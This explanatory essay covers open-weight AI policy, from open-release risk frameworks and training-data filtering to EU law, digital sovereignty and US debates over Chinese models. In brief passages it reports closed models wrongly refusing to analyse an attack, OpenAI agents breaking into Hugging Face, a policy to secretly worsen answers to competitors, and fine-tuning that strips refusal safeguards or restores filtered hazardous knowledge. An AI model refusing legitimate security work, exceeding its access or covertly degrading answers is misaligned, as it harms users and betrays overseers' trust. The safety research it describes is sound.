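A company that sells access to a closed model can test the system its customers will use. Tse and colleagues ask open developers to test the most dangerous version somebody else could make from the weights, and to stop at a lower level of ability than a closed developer would. They distinguish four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's, and argue that the groups cannot be judged separately, because if a skilled team removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result,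 people with no skill can download it.

Developers should then weigh what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it against how well society could cope. A model that is too dangerous to release in January might be acceptable in June if companies have fixed the flaws it could exploit. This assessment puts each model in one of three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and should not publish a red model. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, only hosts and defenders can still act.

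The framework also addresses a weakness in the idea of marginal risk. A developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one somebody released, and so can the next developer. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the total increase is

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

The 5% figure is invented, but it shows why Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

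They take their limits from an earlier framework for AI in general. The hardest part is deciding how much lower to set those limits for open models, and for this they recommend only a "holistic judgment", so two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results. Their own framework is also voluntary. It leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI because the group found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse.

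Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports, and let approved security partners examine the model first. That gave some defenders time to prepare. But under the framework, safety training is the only developer protection that still applies after release, and if Anthropic's tests are right, GLM-5.3's safety training was weak.

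### Removing dangerous material before training

Because people can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, some developers try to keep it from learning dangerous information at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data and compared the results.

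The filter first checked documents against a list of technical terms. More than 90% contained fewer than two of the terms and passed straight away. The strictest version discarded all the others, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

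The filtered models did poorly on questions related to biological threats but about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this substantially, even after 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards added to finished models had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

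These experiments are good evidence that filtering lasts longer than training a model to refuse, but they don't show that filtering would stop a determined group. At the November price of renting a chip, processing 300 million tokens with a model of this size would cost about $25, so the tests did not go far beyond what an individual could afford. The models were also small. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right, so it had less dangerous knowledge to lose than a leading model would.

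Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request or let them search for it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning. Filtering can also make a model less useful to legitimate users, such as a hospital laboratory that wants it to know about dangerous viruses.

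Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
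| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot could reasonably say that the released model was less dangerous than V4.1-Flash, which people could already download. But the released model also solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3, which is the gradual increase that Tse and colleagues warn about.

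Filtering probably had less effect on K3.1 Pro for two reasons. Moonshot built it by training K3 further, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the documents that were filtered out. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and a model that good at understanding programs will find many of their flaws without training on hacking manuals. Biological weapons may depend more on specific facts, which are easier to leave out of the training data.

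### Concentration or misuse

Keeping powerful models closed has dangers too, so even a perfect measure of misuse would not settle whether to release them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use new discoveries. He was less sure about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI. A developer with a one-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be first. If it had published its code and research, competitors might be only two months behind, and would overtake it during a six-month pause. But openness would also make it less likely that one group monopolized the technology.

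Bostrom also thought the answer depended partly on values. Faster progress might save the lives of people who are ill today, but someone mainly concerned with future generations would care more about a slower and safer course. On either view, he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, but not necessarily the release of the system itself.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues agreed that open release had brought large benefits, but argued that some future models might be too dangerous for it. They argued that developers could obtain many of the same benefits in other ways, such as by giving auditors and researchers special access, releasing models in stages and letting the public influence important decisions. In effect, they proposed giving people more voice instead of the means of exit. Nobody can take back a downloaded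 copy, but a company can end these arrangements unless a government enforces them.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the part of that paper on cyberattacks and found that it lacked evidence of marginal risk. The criticism was fair in early 2024, when the danger was mostly a forecast. The tests of K3 and GLM-5.3 now supply some of the missing evidence, at least about what these models can do.

By July 2026 the argument had become a public dispute between companies. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others, argued that a few closed models would create "single points of failure" because their owners could be hacked or make mistakes that outsiders could not see. The letter conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, but said defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Google and OpenAI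 signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had never wanted a ban on open-weight models and considered harmless ones "a public good". He proposed compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that an attacker with a good enough model might quickly make a virus that could cause a pandemic, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

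Both sides would profit from getting their way, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and closed developers lose customers to free alternatives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that stricter scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Compulsory tests might have that effect if they were expensive, though Amodei's exemption would spare most small developers.

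In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, objects to companies making these decisions at all. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons and does not want openness "at all costs". He proposes a publicly and privately funded research centre with enough computing power to work near the frontier, where independent scientists could study the dangers without joining a large AI company.

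### The facts in dispute

Researchers could in principle settle the factual part of this disagreement, including how well closed models' safeguards work against people with time and money. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The safeguards did not stop the group at first, but Anthropic noticed the attacks, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had instead downloaded a model's weights, the model's developer could have done none of this.

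Another question is whether defenders make good use of the months before an open model catches up. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations about five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, but open-source maintainers could not patch them nearly as fast. A longer delay would help only if the maintainers' projects had enough people to write the patches. Defenders outside the programme needed an open model, or a closed one that would do security work for them, to get similar help.

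Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more depends on the field. A model that finds software flaws can favour defence over time, because each fix protects everyone who updates. A vaccine, by contrast, has to reach people one by one. Someone whose photograph appears in an abusive image had no flaw to fix beforehand and can only ask websites to take the image down. A developer can therefore learn little about a particular model from general claims that openness helps defenders or attackers.

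The two sides also disagree about how much power open weights spread. Users of an open model can decide which requests it should refuse and can keep using it without the developer's permission. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies, and the few developers that can train a large model still decide whether there will be another. If open weights spread control over everyday use but leave training as concentrated as before, keeping a dangerous model closed would give up less than the open letter suggests, though people who depend on open models would still lose that control.

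Better records of attacks would help answer several of these questions. Developers of closed models can search their logs when they suspect misuse, and some publish what they find. When a criminal runs an open model on their own server, nobody else can read the logs unless the police seize the machine.

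## How governments use and restrict open software and models

Governments can seize a criminal's server, regulate the companies that sell software, and forbid their citizens to work with certain foreigners. They also use a lot of software, and many European governments depend on a few American companies for e-mail, documents and data storage.

### Running without a foreign supplier's consent

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to keep its systems running without a foreign supplier's consent. Politicians often use the term more loosely, to mean buying from domestic companies. A state can test whether it has sovereignty in the stricter sense by asking which services would stop if a supplier or its government objected tomorrow.

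In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

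A government could also switch to a closed product from a European company. Dirk Schrödter, the digital minister of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, argues against this in *Open Source* (2026), the slides for a talk in Bern. He says it would only replace one proprietary dependence with another, and that using nothing but open source solves the problem. Both claims seem too strong. A European supplier is less exposed to American sanctions, so switching would help in a case like Khan's. Open source solves the problem only for a government that also has somewhere to run the software and people to maintain it.

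### Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft

Schleswig-Holstein's parliament voted for open source in 2020, and the state is now replacing almost all the software its office workers use. The German computer magazine c't (2025) counted just under 30,000 workplaces. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) gives 60,000 computers, possibly because that figure includes schools. The table combines a timetable from Schleswig-Holstein (2024) with later figures from DIHK's *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz* and heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*.

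| New software | What it replaces | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice | Microsoft Office | Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration by late 2025 |
| Open-Xchange and Thunderbird | Microsoft Exchange and Outlook | 41,500 mailboxes moved |
| Nextcloud | Microsoft SharePoint | More than 12,000 users |
| Linux | Windows | Over 200 staff of the state chancellery by September 2026 |
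| A new directory service, which manages logins | Microsoft Active Directory | No date in the 2024 timetable |
| An open telephone system | Deutsche Telekom's system | In stages until 2029 at the latest |

The state's digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million that year. The saving is about €500 for each of 30,000 workplaces. The €15 million is the ministry's own figure, and Schrödter's slides give the same amount for 2025. It also leaves out employees' time. If an hour of work costs €50, ten hours lost by each of 30,000 employees would cancel out a year's saving. Specialists spent more than 16,000 hours helping staff adapt between January and August 2025.

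The e-mail system caused the most trouble. Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), a letter from Schrödter to three parliamentary committees, explains that the state chose to move all the old data to spare employees from sorting it. By mid-September this included over 9 million calendar entries, many with documents attached. They overloaded the database, and planning a meeting became unacceptably slow at times. Technicians reorganised the database over several evenings, while e-mail kept working through a separate component.

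At Schleswig-Holstein's urging, Open-Xchange, the German company that develops the e-mail software the state uses, agreed to improve slow database queries for all its customers. The state also paid for a tool in LibreOffice that helps people make documents accessible to disabled readers. Schleswig-Holstein had this influence because it was a large customer with money to spend, not because of the code's licence. A hospital chain can influence a supplier of closed software in much the same way, but with open software everyone else who uses it benefits too.

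About a fifth of workplaces outside the tax administration still needed Word or Excel in late 2025 because specialised government programs depend on them. Offices had also built their own tools from Excel macros and Access databases, which nobody can convert automatically. OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, had no equivalent replacement. The government had known about missing functions for a year and often had no date for adding them, according to a complaint in a parliamentary question printed in Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (2025).

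Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. In a study the following October, 49% of the state's employees rated the change positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). That is a lukewarm result, but the other 51% did not necessarily oppose the change.

By the stricter test, the state has gained most in e-mail. Dataport, a public body that several German states share, runs the new system, so Microsoft could not switch it off. Windows and Active Directory run on the state's own machines, so they would not stop immediately either, but Microsoft could withhold security updates. Most employees still used Windows in September 2026, when heise online (2026) reported the chancellery's move to Linux.

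### Sanctions on developers and hosts

Open-source projects are subject to national law because the people and companies that run them are. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, removed about a dozen Russians from the public list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". James Bottomley, another maintainer, later relayed the lawyers' explanation that nobody could be on the list if their employer was under American sanctions or was owned by a company that was. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, refused to reverse the decision.

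The GPL still allowed the Russians to download Linux, change it and share the result, because it makes no exception for nationality. They could also submit patches, but maintainers did not have to accept them. In 2023 Jakub Kicinski, the networking maintainer, had already told a developer at the Russian chipmaker Baikal Electronics that he was not comfortable accepting patches from the company. Russia's digital ministry proposed an alternative Linux community. Its developers could legally maintain their own version, but they would have to keep merging thousands of changes from each official release or let the two versions diverge.

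In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions, including accounts of people who had nothing to do with a sanctioned employer. Users there could still reach public projects but lost access to their private ones, and GitHub said the law did not let it give them copies. Those who had saved the files on their own computers still had the code. In January 2021 GitHub obtained a US government licence that let it restore full service in Iran.

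Open-source code can be of little use to a company without the services around it. After the US government restricted trade with the Chinese phone maker Huawei in May 2019, Google could no longer supply the Play Store and its other apps for Huawei's new phones. Huawei kept using Android's published code and later built its own operating system, but its phone sales outside China collapsed.

### The EU's AI Act

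The EU's AI Act distinguishes between AI systems, which are finished applications, and the general-purpose models inside them. It exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. An open-source program that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, so the exemption does not cover it. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

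The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later.

| Duty of the model's developer | Closed model | Exempt open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
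| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and share the model. According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that requires large users to get separate permission does not qualify. DeepSeek V4-Pro's MIT licence would qualify, but Kimi K3's would not because of its $20 million revenue limit.

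The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula used earlier for training costs, Kimi K2 took

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

which is under a third of the limit. Apertus, the Swiss model, took about 6 × 10²⁴. Computation is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it, so the Commission can also designate a model below the limit.

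A hospital that fine-tunes an open model doesn't normally take on the original developer's duties. Under the guidelines, it does so only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is thousands of times below that threshold.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

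Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of software and connected devices. It places most duties on manufacturers, the companies that sell the finished product. A company that builds curl into a television has to check that curl is safe to use, list the product's main software components and supply security updates for as long as people can expect to use the television, normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in curl, it must tell curl's maintainers and give them the code for any fix it writes. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of the manufacturer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

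Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send details within 72 hours. The other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The law sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, such as the Apache foundation. Stewards are organisations other than manufacturers that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. From December 2027, they need a written security policy and must cooperate with regulators. They must also report exploited flaws in software they help develop. Regulators cannot fine them. The law places no duties on people who contribute to projects they are not responsible for, or on developers who publish code without making a business of it.

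A television maker is now responsible for curl's flaws in its own product, so it has a stronger reason to pay Stenberg for a support contract. But it can also meet its duties by having its own staff patch curl, or by sending maintainers more questions without paying them.

### The American debate over Chinese models

The United States had no comparable law in the second half of 2026, and its government pursued several policies at once. In August the White House was preparing a voluntary framework for testing advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. Three people familiar with the plan said it would exempt open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto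 licensing system and noted that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

The exemption made some sense while open models were clearly weaker than the best closed ones, but less after GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in September. If an open model fails a test after release, nobody can withdraw its published weights.

Later in August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, a move Nvidia and other companies opposed, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). Its new 24-page national security technology strategy, however, did not mention open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Instead of a ban, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

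On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States had no open alternative that could compete at the price. The chairs compared the models to network equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought despite official warnings. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

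The report's example of Airbnb only partly fits the comparison with Huawei. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and an assistant based on them handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had no contract with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. Buyers of Huawei's equipment needed the company for updates and repairs, but Alibaba cannot change or switch off the copy Airbnb already has.

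The chairs are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can fine-tune it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from. They also point out that models can behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Part of their evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot judge it. They also cite a public case, a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

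Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' main recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also call for an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like in practice and whether anyone could carry it out. Both depend on whom the government tries to stop.

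| Measure | Whom it would affect | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal contracts and critical infrastructure | Contractors, power companies and similar firms | All other business and private use |
| Ban on hosting Chinese models | Cloud companies and their customers | Models on users' own machines |
| Ban on all commercial use | Every American company | Criminals, hobbyists and foreign companies |
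| Ban on downloading or sharing weights | Hosts such as Hugging Face, and individuals | Existing copies and foreign websites |
| Compulsory safety tests for all models | Developers and hosts that want American customers | Models that pass, and copies people already have |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting is a plausible chokepoint for the largest models. Nearly all users of Kimi K3, for example, rely on a cloud company, and a government can find and fine cloud companies. Controls on hosting would not stop someone from running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits on a good personal computer, where no inspector would see it.

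Inspectors would also have to recognise a Chinese model. Its original file is easy to identify by its hash, but fine-tuning changes the hash. Researchers can often tell whether one model came from another by comparing their weights, but only if the company hands its weights over. A rule would have to specify how much retraining makes a model American.

The government may lack the legal power for the broader measures. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read weights to exchange ideas, so the argument for protecting weights is weaker. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model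 Weights*, considers it an open question whether the First Amendment covers weights, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

Critics also expect a ban to do economic harm. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that it would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban to the very high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which keep those cars out and, by its account, have raised prices. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes compulsory safety tests for every model, whatever its origin. The tests would deal with dangerous abilities, but users of a Chinese model that passed could still depend on its developer for the next version.

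A ban would work better on large, law-abiding companies such as Airbnb than on criminals, so it would address the chairs' worry about dependence better than their worry about cyberattacks. Even for dependence, the narrower limits on federal contracts and infrastructure would cover the uses where suddenly losing the models would matter most, without taking cheap models away from everyone else.

Governments also disagree about what they are regulating. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no common standard for when developers should release an advanced model openly.

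### Why China supports open release

China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. The report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the strategy as giving away the weights, selling the products and services around them, and controlling the resulting dependence. The strategy applies Spolsky's argument about complements to a country.

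At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China's Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's technology, especially with poorer countries. He could mean this and still want the influence that sharing would bring, since a country that teaches its engineers to use China's Qwen models is likely to keep using them.

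China also has defensive reasons to support open software and models. Huawei could keep using open code after American sanctions cut it off from closed services. Chinese developers have since lost access to leading American models; OpenAI, for example, blocked its service for developers in mainland China in July 2024. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. Many of those users would not send confidential data to a server in China but will run a Chinese model themselves.

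The House report says state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, but this support does not show that the government directs each release. Alibaba and Moonshot have their own commercial reasons for releasing models, and both have tightened their terms as their models improved. The report also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. If it did, it would give up some foreign influence to keep a domestic advantage.

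### A foreign service or a foreign file

Suppose a German hospital uses AI to draft letters and can choose between an American closed service and an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which it would run on its own server. If the US government ordered the American company to stop serving German hospitals, the hospital would lose the service that day. If the Chinese government gave Moonshot a similar order, the hospital could keep using the model it already had but couldn't get the next version.

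A Chinese model running on a hospital's own server cannot send patients' records to China by itself if the hospital blocks the server from contacting outside computers. Italy's privacy regulator in effect treated DeepSeek's app differently from its model in January 2025. It blocked the app over its handling of personal data, but Italians could still download the model's weights and run them on their own machines.

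A model that the hospital keeps will fall behind. At the rate Mozilla used in its comparison, the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so after a year without updates the gap would grow by a factor of

2^(12/5.5) ≈ 4.5

This may not matter for letters, but a security team that has to find flaws before attackers do would be in trouble within months. The hospital would also have to correct the model's faults itself, and it would still depend on American chips.

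A closed service can also fail users in its own country. When OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, leading closed models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. Hugging Face, an American company, used China's GLM-5.2 instead, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The article's writer, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which signed July's open letter in favour of open weights. He uses the case to argue that open models let an organisation own its AI instead of renting it.

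Ownership fairly describes what the hospital has today, but not its position in three years. The hospital could reduce the risk by keeping copies of models from several countries and writing its software so that staff can replace one model with another in a few days. It should also practise switching, because Schleswig-Holstein discovered how much depended on Excel macros only when it tried to leave Microsoft.
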